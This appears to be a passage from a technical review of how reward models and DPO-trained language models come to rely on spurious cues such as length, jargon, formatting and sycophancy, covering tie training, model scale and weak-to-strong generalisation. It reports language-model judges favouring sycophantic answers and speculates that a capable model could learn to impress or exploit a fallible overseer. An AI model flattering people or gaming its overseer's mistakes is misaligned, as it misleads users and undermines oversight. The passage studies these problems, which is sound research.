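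Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested human and AI judges on the same pairs of answers. They used GPT-4o to make answers longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else fixed. They also had the comparison answer rewritten, so that rewriting itself would not reveal which version had been edited. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and used the majority view. They scored the same pairs with four reward models and had three commercial language models judge them.

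Across the five features, reward models and judges favoured the edited version in more than 60% of cases. The average correlation between the features and the choices was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked the added features, while the reward model tended to favour them.

The averages combine features with very different results. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For the jargon-heavy version, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models favoured the version with more structure, such as numbered lists, 89.5% of the time, and people did about as often. Human raters split roughly evenly on sycophantic answers. The reward models chose these slightly less often than people did, but the commercial models chose them 75 to 85% of the time, which matters to developers who use such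 a model as the overseer.

People disliked added length, even though votes favour long answers. The likeliest explanation is that long answers usually say more, and people reward the extra content but not padding. Jargon shows the same pattern more clearly. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data that had trained the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Jargon probably accompanies expertise in natural answers, but it put people off when it was added on its own. A reward model trained on the natural pairs rarely sees jargon without expertise, so the problem seems to be that labels for such cases are missing, not that the existing labels are wrong. This is uncertain because different people labelled the training data and the edited pairs.

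A high win rate on edited pairs can exaggerate how strongly a reward model favors a cue. In the same training data, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly that preference would score structure 0.64 points higher, since log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. Structure would then win 100% of otherwise equal pairs, because the win rate counts only which answer scores higher, not by how much. So the 89.5% win rate for structure is no evidence that the reward models favor it more than their labels warrant. The length result is better evidence of such a bias, because the models and the raters had opposite preferences.

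The human judgments are noisy as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement on a scale that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a split vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, which is no better than chance, although as a group they leaned against the longer answer. Overall, the reward models and judges contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For these two features, a good part of the disagreement must come from noise in the majority vote.

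If the edited answers are assumed to be worse, people caught about 66% of the padded answers and 79% of the jargon-heavy ones, while the reward models caught 40% and 52%. That assumption is shaky. In the researchers' own example, the longer answer about exercise adds that people should do at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. The evidence is firmest for vagueness. Those pairs were mostly technical questions about language research, and the researchers, who know the subject, judged them themselves and agreed with each other most of the time. The reward models disagreed with the researchers' majority judgment on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. None of the five tests measured how often such answers appear in ordinary data.

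Formatting gives the most controlled evidence on how reward models acquire a bias. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of answers that were identical except for a formatting feature such as bold text or a list. Some reward models preferred the bold version almost every time (98% for one), while another preferred it in only 37.5% of pairs. This shows that reliance on a format varies widely between models trained on different data. Because the content of each pair is the same, the test cannot measure how often a model catches a worse answer. It also involved no human raters.

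They then tried to create the bias deliberately. They removed every training pair that contained bold text or lists and trained a reward model on the rest, which gave win rates close to neutral, at 57.5% for bold and 51% for lists. Next they added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the format.

| Added pairs, as a share of the training data | Win rate of the bold version | Win rate of the list version |
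|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Less than 1% of the data was enough to produce a strong bias, but the researchers had already deleted every other pair with formatting in it. The added pairs were therefore the reward model's only evidence about formatting, and all of them favoured it, so the result doesn't show that reward models overreact to cues. Real training data also contains formatted answers that lost, so the same few hundred pairs would probably have a smaller effect there.

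## Why a learner uses the cue even when every label is correct

The overseers described so far were often wrong about misleading answers. Now suppose they are always right, so the catch rate is 1 and the better answer wins every comparison in which it looks worse. Waterbirds came close to this case, and the classifier still relied on the background. Moya and colleagues argue that learning from comparisons has the same weakness. They prove a version of the claim for a simple linear learner, then test a neural network and a small language model. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) explains the work to a wider audience, and readers raised an important objection under the post.

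### How the cue gains weight

The linear learner scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. With one core feature and one cue, the winner of a comparison outscores the loser by

$$\beta\,(\theta_c \Delta_c + \theta_s \Delta_s)$$

where Δ_c is how much more of the core feature the winner has than the loser, and Δ_s is the same difference for the cue. The two θ values are the amounts by which training has changed each weight, and β is the penalty strength from DPO. The analysis concerns DPO, but the same argument covers reward models.

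The proof rests on three assumptions. First, cues never sway the overseer, so a learner that copied the overseer perfectly would give them no weight. Second, the data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error. Third, the scores of the two answers stay close together, well under one point apart, so a straight line can approximate the logistic function in the pairwise loss.

At the start of training, the average push on the cue's weight is (β/2)μ_s, where μ_s is the average of Δ_s. Good answers usually look good, so even when every label is correct, winners have more of the cue on average and its weight rises from the first step.

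Later training could in principle undo the early rise. To find out, Moya and colleagues solve for the point where the average push on every weight is zero. For one core feature and one cue, their solution simplifies to

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\overbrace{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s}^{\text{mean bias}} \;-\; \overbrace{\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}^{\text{leakage}}}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

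Here μ_c is the average of Δ_c, Σ_cc and Σ_ss are the averages of Δ_c² and Δ_s², and Σ_cs is the average of the product Δ_cΔ_s. The mean-bias term comes from winners having more of the cue. The leakage term comes from the cue and the core feature varying together, which puts signal from one into the weight of the other. The leakage term has a minus sign and can push the cue's weight below zero, in which case the model still relies on the cue, for example by marking answers down for sounding confident.

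Under the theorem, if μ_s or Σ_cs is not zero, the cue's weight is "generically" not zero either, meaning that the two terms cancel only for exceptional data. The exceptions include the natural case where the overseer looks only at quality and the cue difference between two answers is on average proportional to their quality difference, which makes μ_s/μ_c equal to Σ_cs/Σ_cc. The terms also cancel, without the straight-line approximation, when the overseer's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with strengths that depend only on the core features, as long as the learner can read those features. So the theorem does not show that correct labels always lead to reliance on the cue.

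The terms don't cancel when the cue and the core feature are related in some other way. Suppose the better answer leads on quality by 1 point in half of all comparisons and by 3 points in the other half. It also sounds more confident by 1 point in 90% of comparisons and less confident by 1 point in the other 10%. The comparisons are hard, so the overseer picks the better answer 60% of the time, however confident either one sounds. Then μ_c = 0.4, μ_s = 0.16, Σ_cc = 5, Σ_ss = 1 and Σ_cs = 1.6. The mean-bias term is 0.80 and the leakage term is 0.64. The cue gets a weight of 0.131/β, and the core feature gets 0.118/β.

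| Better answer's lead on quality | Better answer sounds | Share of comparisons | Better answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | more confident | 45% | 0.49 |
| 1 point | more confident | 45% | 0.25 |
| 3 points | less confident | 5% | 0.22 |
| 1 point | less confident | 5% | −0.01 |

The learner ranks the last group the wrong way round, although a rule based on quality alone would get every comparison right. This happens because the learner is a poor fit for the overseer. The learner's score has to rise three times as much for a 3-point lead as for a 1-point lead, but the overseer is equally reliable on both. Confidence differs by the same amount in both, so giving it some weight improves the fit. The example needs some overseer noise to keep the scores close together, but the noise doesn't cause the wrong ranking, because it is just as common in the misleading comparisons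 as in the others.

The terms also don't cancel when the learner measures quality imperfectly, which is probably more common in practice. Suppose the overseer can tell whether a proof is valid, but the learner has only a noisy measure of validity and an exact measure of tone. Tone then gives the learner information about the overseer's choice beyond what it gets from the proof, so using tone lowers the loss. If tone matches validity perfectly in the training data, the linear learner puts all its weight on tone and none on the noisy measure.

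Two of the paper's linear simulations bear on the cancelling case. In the first, the overseer followed the Bradley-Terry model on the core features alone, and the cues were correlated with those features. By the reasoning above, the cue weights should settle near zero. They overshot the predicted value, then drifted downward, but were still above it when training stopped after 15,000 steps, so a learner can rely on a cue for a long time even when the ideal solution ignores it. In the second, the labels again came from the core features alone, yet accuracy levelled off just below chance when the researchers reversed the cue, which is hard to reconcile with the cancellation. The researchers capped the total size of the weights here, which favours spreading weight over correlated features, but the cap may not explain so low a score.

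### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The weight the learner gives the cue depends only on averages over the training data. Adding comparisons from the same source makes the estimates of those averages more precise but doesn't change the averages, so the learner settles on the same weight with more certainty.

This is consistent with the earlier count of labels, where the quality rule's lead over the cue rule grew with the data, because that count compared two fixed rules. The learner here blends both features, and the blend that best fits the training data can include the cue.

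Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall on new data into two gaps. The first is between the best possible model for the new data and the model that unlimited training data would produce. The second is between the unlimited-data model and the one produced from a limited sample. Only the second gap shrinks with more data. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons cut it to about a tenth.

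How much harm the first part does depends on how the cue behaves after training. If the core features keep the same averages, the training objective changes on the new data by approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_s\left(\mu_s^{\text{new}}-\mu_s^{\text{train}}\right)$$

When winners have as much of the cue as they did in training, the change is about zero, and relying on the cue does no harm on average. When the cue's link to quality weakens or reverses, the change is negative. Different training data would help. In the confidence example, if half of the comparisons were misleading instead of a tenth, μ_s and Σ_cs would both be zero, so the cue's weight would be zero too.

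### Tests on a neural network and a language model

In the neural network experiment, each item had a hidden quality score. A fixed random transformation mixed ten core features, ten correlated spurious features and one strong shortcut feature before the network received them, so it had to learn which information to use. On test pairs where the spurious features pointed to the worse item, the network's accuracy was about 25%. Guessing would give 50%, so it was following the cue in most of these pairs. Accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

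In the experiment's training data, the shortcut was the best available guide to the labels. The core features recorded quality with noise as large as the usual spread in quality, while the shortcut recorded it almost exactly. The result therefore illustrates what happens when a learner can read the cue more accurately than quality, and gives less reason to expect such extreme reliance on the cue when the two are equally easy to read.

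In the language model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had to pick the better of two invented hotels for a traveller based on their descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined the right answer. Details such as street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees did not, but in the training data they had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value. The program that generated the hotels used that value to mark the better one as the winner every time, so every label was correct.

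After DPO training, the model chose the better hotel in 92% of test pairs that resembled the training data. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it. The model was still using price and distance, or it would have done worse than chance on the reversed pairs, but it also relied on lobby sizes and street numbers enough to lose 28 percentage points.

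The experiment used small models and artificial cues, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves almost no misleading cases in the training data. Real data contain more of them, which should weaken the effect. Still, the experiment shows that correct labels alone are not enough to prevent reliance on a cue.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. The developer collects pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in their cues, randomly labels one answer in each pair as the winner, and adds the pairs to the ordinary training data. The loss function stays the same.

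Random labels on tied answers are useful because the pairwise loss is lowest, on average, when both answers get the same score. Suppose the model scores one answer 2 points higher because that answer sounds more confident. The loss then averages 1.13 over the two possible labels, compared with 0.69 if the scores were equal. Training therefore pushes the scores together. Because the answers have the same core features, this requires giving the cue less weight.

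In the formula for the cue's weight, ties increase Σ_ss and otherwise only dilute all the averages equally. Suppose ties make up a quarter of the training data in the confidence example, and the two tied answers differ by 1 point in confidence. The cue's weight then falls from 0.131/β to 0.078/β, and the core feature's weight rises from 0.118/β to 0.135/β because less of its signal goes to the cue. With these weights, the better answer scores higher in all four groups, including the one the learner had ranked wrongly.

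Moya and colleagues also give an upper limit on the share of the cue's weight that remains:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

where α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, λ_0 is the average squared cue difference in ordinary pairs, and σ² is the same quantity for ties. With 25% ties whose cues vary five times as much as in ordinary pairs, at most 37.5% of the weight remains. The limit depends on an assumption that excludes badly designed ties, which could strengthen the pull towards the cue by way of the core features. Measured reductions in the linear simulations were close to the formula.

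When ties made up a quarter of its training data, the neural network's accuracy on reversed cues rose from about 25% to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs. With much smaller sets, the ties had little visible effect because sampling error was the larger problem. In the hotel experiment, the researchers added 30% ties to the full set of ordinary pairs and tried two types. "Informative" ties gave one hotel the best possible spurious details and the other the worst, while the other type had little contrast.

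| Training data for Llama-3.2-1B | Details as in training | Details unrelated to value | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The model with informative ties did better on reversed details than on unrelated ones, probably because of how the researchers built the tests. The reversed details were still determined by a hotel's value, so two hotels of nearly equal value had nearly equal details, and a small leftover weight on those details rarely changed the model's choice. When the details were unrelated to value, two hotels of nearly equal value could differ greatly in lobby size, and the same small weight could decide between them. If this explanation is right, informative ties greatly reduced the model's reliance on the details but did not eliminate it.

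The models trained with ties also saw more data, which could explain part of the gain. Thornley and colleagues reply that the low-contrast ties added just as much data but helped less on the reversed test. They also note that adding ordinary pairs did not help the neural network.

Thornley and colleagues favor ties over other data mainly because ties can reduce a model's reliance on cues that nobody has identified. A developer who knows that length misleads the model can write pairs in which the shorter answer is better, but this requires identifying the cue first, and too many such pairs could make the model averse to length. Ties only need to contain answers that differ in the cue, and they stop changing the model's weight on that cue once it reaches zero. Annotators could supply ties by marking two answers as about equally good. They have the impression that some companies already collect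 such judgments but leave them out of training. Alternatively, a model could rewrite an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and annotators could check the result.

Labeling the ties at random matters. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead always marks the answer in the usually losing style as the winner, and weights the ties so that the average style difference between winners and losers is zero. This cancels the mean bias at the start of training but, according to the paper, leakage through the correlation between facts and style remains.

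### Choosing which ties to use

Ties cost effort to collect and computation to train on, and they are not equally useful. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out which ones to keep. They begin with the push that a single tie gives the cue's weight, which is proportional to

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

where *d* is the difference in cues between the two answers and *m* is the difference in score that the model currently gives them. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as *m* grows. A tie that the model already scores equally gives no push at all. At a score difference of 0.2 the factor is 0.10, at 2 it is 0.76, and beyond that it changes little.

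How far this push moves the model also depends on how strongly the ordinary pairs resist it and on how the core weights readjust. The researchers combine these effects into an estimate of each tie's influence, which is how much adding it would lower the model's reliance on spurious features. Some ties have a negative influence, so adding them would increase that reliance. Keeping the ties with the largest influence is best as long as the ties' total weight in training is small. With a larger weight, the effects of ties with similar cue differences begin to overlap.

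Calculating influence for a neural network takes a lot of computation and, in principle, requires knowing which features are spurious. The researchers therefore derive a rule that takes less computation, which is to run the model on every candidate tie and keep those with the largest score differences. They prove that this is the best rule on average when only the scores are available, provided that the cue differences follow a bell-shaped distribution similar in shape to the one in the ordinary data. In linear learners, neural networks and language models, both rules needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce spurious reliance by about the same amount.

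Both rules assume that the candidates are ties. The researchers create these ties by taking the winning answer from an ordinary comparison and changing its spurious features in a known way that leaves its core features roughly intact. Developers can often find such a change for length or formatting. Finding one for a persuasive but wrong argument is harder, because any edit that makes the argument less persuasive may also change what it claims.

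### Who decides that two answers are equally good?

A commenter on Thornley and colleagues' post asked how tie training would handle the cue that matters most, "looks good to a fallible human judge". Building a tie for that cue requires finding two answers that are equally good but don't look equally good. The authors replied that tie training doesn't make such pairs easier to find. They intended it for goal misgeneralization, not reward misspecification, so it assumes the labels are correct.

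Another comment described the harder case in more detail. Suppose an answer's appearance at a quick glance has a correlation of 0.8 with its real quality, and the labels follow the quick glance. The model then puts nearly all its weight on that appearance, because nothing predicts the labels better. Real quality isn't available for building ties, so the best substitute is how good an answer looks after careful study. This might have a correlation of 0.95 with quality, and its errors would tend to be the same as those from a quick glance. The developer can then collect pairs that look equally good after careful study but differ at a quick glance. The authors agreed, and thought that tie training can't take a model beyond careful judgment but can still reduce the weight on the quick impression and on any other cue that happens to differ within the pairs.

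The linear model shows where such ties lead. Suppose a careful reviewer still counts 1 point of confidence as worth *k* points of quality. Two answers then look equal to the reviewer when one is ahead by 1 point on confidence and behind by *k* points on quality. Random labels push the model to score this pair equally, which happens when

$$\theta_s = k\,\theta_c$$

With enough of these ties, the cue's weight moves towards *k* times the core weight instead of towards zero. If *k* is 0.5 for the quick labels and careful study lowers it to 0.1, the ties are a large improvement. But if the cue didn't influence the original labels and the model already gave it less than *k* times the core weight, the same ties would make the model rely on the cue more.

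Errors unrelated to the cue are less of a problem. Moya and colleagues simulated ties whose answers differed randomly in quality, by far less than they differed in the cue. These near-ties still reduced spurious reliance about as much as the formulas predicted, with slight harm to the core weights. But the simulation drew the quality differences independently of the cue differences, so it did not include the ties that a reviewer swayed by the cue produces, in which the worse answer systematically looks better.

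Thornley and colleagues argue that asking for a tie is at least safer than asking which of two nearly equal answers is better, because a cue can easily sway such a close judgment. That seems right when the answers look alike. However, the most useful ties have large differences in their cues, and a biased reviewer is most likely to overlook a real difference in quality in those pairs. Selecting ties by score difference could add to the problem, because a large difference between two supposedly equal answers may mean either that the model rewards a cue or that it has detected a mistake the reviewer missed. In the second case, random labels would train the model to ignore the mistake.

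Tie training therefore still depends on the overseer's judgment, but it takes less of their time. A developer could label most of the data quickly and carefully study only the tenth or quarter that consists of ties. The gain would be the difference between quick and careful judgment, which could be large for padding or flattery and close to zero for an argument that experts can't fault after a week. None of the experiments measured this gain, because the ties came from programs with access to the true quality of every item. A more direct test would use ties certified by a judge with a known preference for length or confidence, then check whether the trained model's reliance on that cue falls to the judge's level or below.

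## Whether more capable models rely on cues less

The largest learner in the tie-training experiments was a language model with about a billion parameters. Overseers will have the most trouble judging models far more capable than that, so it matters whether reliance on cues shrinks or grows as models improve. "More capable" can mean a larger network, more pretraining, or a student that outperforms its teacher, and the evidence differs for each.

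### Larger networks can memorise the exceptions

The early evidence on size was discouraging. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues followed up their Waterbirds work by training models of increasing size with a loss that gives every group the same total weight. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land, so a model that relies on the background incurs a high loss during training.

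Small models responded as intended. On the celebrity photos, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new images from the group it did worst on. As the researchers widened the network until it fitted every training image, that figure rose above 60%, while average error fell. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained image network. The best version had a worst-group error of 26.6%, but the error was at least 42.4% for versions large enough to fit all the training images.

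A large model can classify most training pictures by their background and memorise the few whose background is misleading. Memorising a picture of a waterbird in a forest doesn't help the model classify new ones, but it brings the training loss on those few pictures close to zero. Giving them extra weight then changes little.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the choice of feature to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible, which favoured the cue in their simulation. They generated 3,000 training points, 90% of them from the majority groups, with far more noise in the core feature than in the cue. The best rule based on the core feature alone would misclassify about 16% of the points, or roughly 480. A rule based on the cue would misclassify only the 300 minority points, which leaves fewer exceptions to memorise. The small models reached a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest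 levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, or replaced the cue with noise, the largest models did best on the worst group.

All 300 minority points had correct labels. When an overseer's label follows the cue instead, a model that relies on the cue has no exception to memorise. A low catch rate therefore leaves fewer exceptions and makes the cue rule even easier to fit.

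### Pretraining helps if there are counterexamples

The result for model size depends on the reweighted loss, which requires knowing each example's group. Developers who train on human judgments rarely know which answers are misleading, so training without reweighting is the more relevant case. There, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size, so it had less room to fall as models grew.

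Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training across several network designs for images and text, with and without pretraining. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting, and sometimes did better. Larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the sentence pairs in which "never" and "nothing" signal a contradiction. They advise using larger pretrained models when group labels are unknown.

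Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied why early pretrained language models such as BERT are more robust to spurious cues in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They found that pretrained models generalise better from the few training examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. When such examples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Training on related tasks at the same time helped, mainly because the models then learned more from the same few examples.

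Pretraining therefore helps a model learn more from counterexamples, but a misleading answer is a counterexample only if its label contradicts the cue. In the earlier set of 1,000 answers, a catch rate of 0.3 would make 30 of the misleading answers counterexamples, while the other 70 would support the cue. A model that generalises better from examples should learn more from both kinds.

A better learner won't necessarily drop the cue, either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its error on new data like the training data, so some reliance can improve ordinary test performance. A developer who selects models by such tests could therefore favour the ones that use the cue.

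Results for recent language models are mixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models of three sizes on an instruction-following task with a planted spurious pattern. The table gives their accuracy at a spurious ratio of 90%. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad.

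| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| KTO | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| DPO | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |

The largest model ranked first with DPO, second with KTO and last with supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the researchers also report results at a spurious ratio of 10%. Raising the ratio to 90% lowered the largest model's score by 4.2 points and the smallest model's by 1.6. These gaps are small, and noise could explain much of them, but they give no sign that larger models are less affected.

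### Minority groups in weak-to-strong training

A superhuman system would also learn from an overseer weaker than itself. Liu and colleagues study when a student in that situation outperforms its teacher, with minority groups in the training data of both. The teacher learns from a small set of examples whose labels are correct apart from random noise, then labels a large new set for the student.

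The theory uses the example of cows, which usually stand in pastures, and camels, which usually stand in deserts. The core feature describes the animal, and the group feature describes whether the background is typical for that animal. The correct answer is a number that depends on the core feature in the same way whether or not the background is typical. Both models can combine the two features, so either can fit one rule to typical pictures and another to atypical ones. This flexibility doesn't help, because the same rule is correct for all pictures, and it lets the models fit noise.

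The part of the student's error that comes from spurious correlation is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2\,\gamma_z}{\sigma_\xi^2}\;\Big\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T+(\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\,\mu_S\Big\|^2$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| η_ℓ | minority share in the labeled data that trained the teacher |
| η_u | minority share in the data that the teacher labels for the student |
| η_t | minority share in the test data (1 for a test on the minority alone) |
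| μ_T, μ_S | how far apart the two groups lie in the teacher's and the student's features |
| Ξ | overlap between the teacher's and the student's ways of representing the group (0 if there is none) |
| σ_ξ² | spread of the group feature within a group |
| σ_y² | random noise in the teacher's training labels |
| γ_z | number of core-feature dimensions divided by the number of labeled examples |

The teacher's version of the term has only (η_t − η_ℓ)μ_T inside the bars. Label noise also gives each model an error that would exist without any spurious correlation. In units of σ_y²γ_z, this error is *p_T* for the teacher and 1 plus the squared size of Ξ for the student, where *p_T* − 1 is the number of group-feature dimensions the teacher uses. The student has a further error that becomes negligible when the teacher labels enough examples.

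Suppose Ξ is zero, *p_T* is 5, and the squared separation of the groups in the teacher's features, ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ², is 10. The errors on minority examples, in the same units, are then:

| Minority share for the teacher | Minority share for the student | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.5 | 1.0 |

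The student does best when its training data has the same share of atypical pictures as the teacher's, even if that share is only 5%. A fitted rule is most accurate near the middle of the data it was fitted to, so the teacher's errors on typical and atypical pictures partly offset each other in the mix it trained on. A student that can't represent the teacher's separate rules learns their average over its own data, so the teacher's errors offset best when the student trains on the same mix. Otherwise, the leftover error grows with the square of the difference between the two shares.

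The gain can disappear. Liu and colleagues give an example, with Ξ still at zero, in which the teacher's training data has 40% minority examples, the student's has 10%, and both are tested on balanced data. Once the squared separation exceeds 12.5(*p_T* − 1), which is 50 in the example above, the student does worse than its teacher no matter how many labels it gets. The gain also shrinks when the two models represent groups in similar ways, because the student then copies more of the teacher's error.

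### Image experiments and confident examples

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with five pretrained image networks, which they paired as teachers and students, training only the final layer of each. They used four datasets: Waterbirds, faces in which age correlates with gender, objects on matching backgrounds, and a set they built from cats indoors and dogs outdoors. They measured the gain as the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on balanced test data.

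When the teacher was trained on balanced data, giving the student more minority examples raised its gain in average accuracy over the teacher in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the teacher was trained on the original, imbalanced data, students trained on equally imbalanced data beat their teachers on average on all four datasets. Moving the student's data closer to balance then lowered the gain in average accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations, and the gain in worst-group accuracy in 22 of 30. Balancing the groups is a standard remedy for spurious correlation, but here it gave the student more of the examples that its teacher labeled badly.

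The researchers then added a second round of training, in which the student retrains on only the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes strong disagreement with the teacher less. If the student gives the teacher's label a 1% chance, the usual loss is 4.6, while the new one is about 1.4 at one of the settings they tried. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 cases. For Waterbirds with a biased teacher and balanced student data, worst-group accuracy rose by 32% in relative terms, which would take a student from 50% to 66%.

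Almost all the confident examples came from the majority groups, and the teacher had labeled nearly all of them correctly. Selecting them removed most of the minority examples, yet the student did better on minority test images. Many of the minority examples had wrong labels, and dropping them also brought the student's training mix closer to the teacher's. In this setting, training on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while going back to the usual loss lowered it by 2.4.

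This works only if the student's features already favor the bird over the background, since majority examples can be classified correctly by either. The student must also be unsure about the misleading cases. When a waterbird appears in a forest, the bird and the background suggest different labels, which lowers the classifier's confidence. A student that had learned what impresses an overseer might be confident in a fluent wrong answer. The researchers also tuned the size of the confident subset, and they took any validation data they needed from the balanced, correctly labeled set, which a developer with fallible overseers would not have.

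### A teacher that errs only by chance

The theory gives reason for optimism about human oversight only if human errors resemble the teacher's. Liu and colleagues prove that with unlimited labeled data the teacher would recover the truth exactly, whatever the minority share, so all its errors come from having a small, noisy sample. Human errors can differ, because a person who finds confident prose convincing will still find it convincing after reading more of it.

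A small change to their set-up shows what a fooled overseer would do. Let the labels be correct for typical examples and exactly reversed for atypical ones, which is a catch rate of zero. If the true score is *f* and a share η of the student's data is atypical, a student that can't tell the groups apart learns the average:

$$(1-\eta)\,f+\eta\,(-f)=(1-2\eta)\,f$$

At η = 5% this is 0.9*f*, so the student ranks examples correctly in both groups, even though its overseer ranked every atypical one backwards. At 50% the labels cancel and the student learns nothing. A student that can tell the groups apart can instead learn the reversed ranking for the atypical group, and even unlimited data won't correct this, because more data makes the student fit the overseer's labels more exactly.

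So a student can overcome its overseer's systematic errors if it cannot detect what misled the overseer. Liu and colleagues build a similar assumption into their definition of a stronger model, which represents the group feature with no more dimensions than the weaker model does and separates it better from the core feature. This is reasonable for photographs, where a stronger network plausibly has a simpler representation of a typical habitat, but doubtful for language models and human readers. A model that writes better than its overseer probably also has a more accurate sense of which answers will impress the overseer, and could use it to predict the overseer's mistakes.

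### The reward-modelling task

Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer is the task closest to training on human judgments among those Burns and colleagues tried in 2023. The table compares it with the other tasks by the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that students recovered, which was smallest on this task.

| Task | Ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
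|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification | over 20% with the weakest teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | larger share | rewarding the student's own confident predictions: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close | smaller share | training through models of intermediate size |
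| Human preferences between answers | about 10%, almost never above 20% | little improvement | first training the student to write the conversations in the data |

The last remedy trains the student to produce the kind of text it will later judge, without using information about which answers people preferred. This raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues suspect that it makes the relevant concepts more prominent in the student. They acknowledge that some of the text may have come from people or stronger models, which could have passed on some of their ability. Stopping training at the best moment, which they could identify only by checking against the correct labels, added about 5 points. Together, the two methods recovered 30–40%. Training through intermediate models brought no improvement on this task.

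They list the difference between the tasks as an open question. Perhaps pretraining teaches a model what makes a sentence a contradiction more clearly than what a company's raters like.

The low figure also can't be read as a measure of reliance on cues, because the reference labels are the raters' own choices. If raters tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers, a student that had learned this preference would score higher on those pairs than one that ignored length.

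Later work reports better results on the same kind of task. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter students on labels from teachers of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They used six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Students often matched or approached a model trained on the original labels when tested on new examples from the dataset they had trained on.

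The comparison with Burns and colleagues is loose, however, because the gap between teacher and ceiling could be tiny. In one case the student recovered 1,537.5% of it. A figure that large can arise when, for example, the student beats its teacher by 1.5 points and the ceiling beats the teacher by 0.1. The students' lead over their teachers was often small too. One Qwen student led its teacher by 1.48 points on the harmlessness data it had trained on and by 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset.

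Performance on other datasets was generally unstable. Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels shifts the student away from the more general features it learned in pretraining and towards features specific to one dataset. They tried to prevent this by penalising changes in the student's internal representations. In one case, this raised the student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of their 60 comparisons. This fits the idea that pretrained knowledge offers some protection if training doesn't overwrite it.

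They also tested a method in which the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer, guided by stated principles, and the weak model makes the final choice. A student trained this way on one helpfulness dataset beat its teacher by 9.95 and 6.25 points on the two others, but scored 15.67 points below it on the first. The strong model's reasons may have been better than the annotators' habits, or they may only have suited the other annotators better. Each dataset has its own annotators and standards, and Le and colleagues score every model against the annotators' labels, so a student that drops a cue and a student that misjudges what its raters prefer can get the same score.

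## When labels follow the cue: learning to predict the overseer

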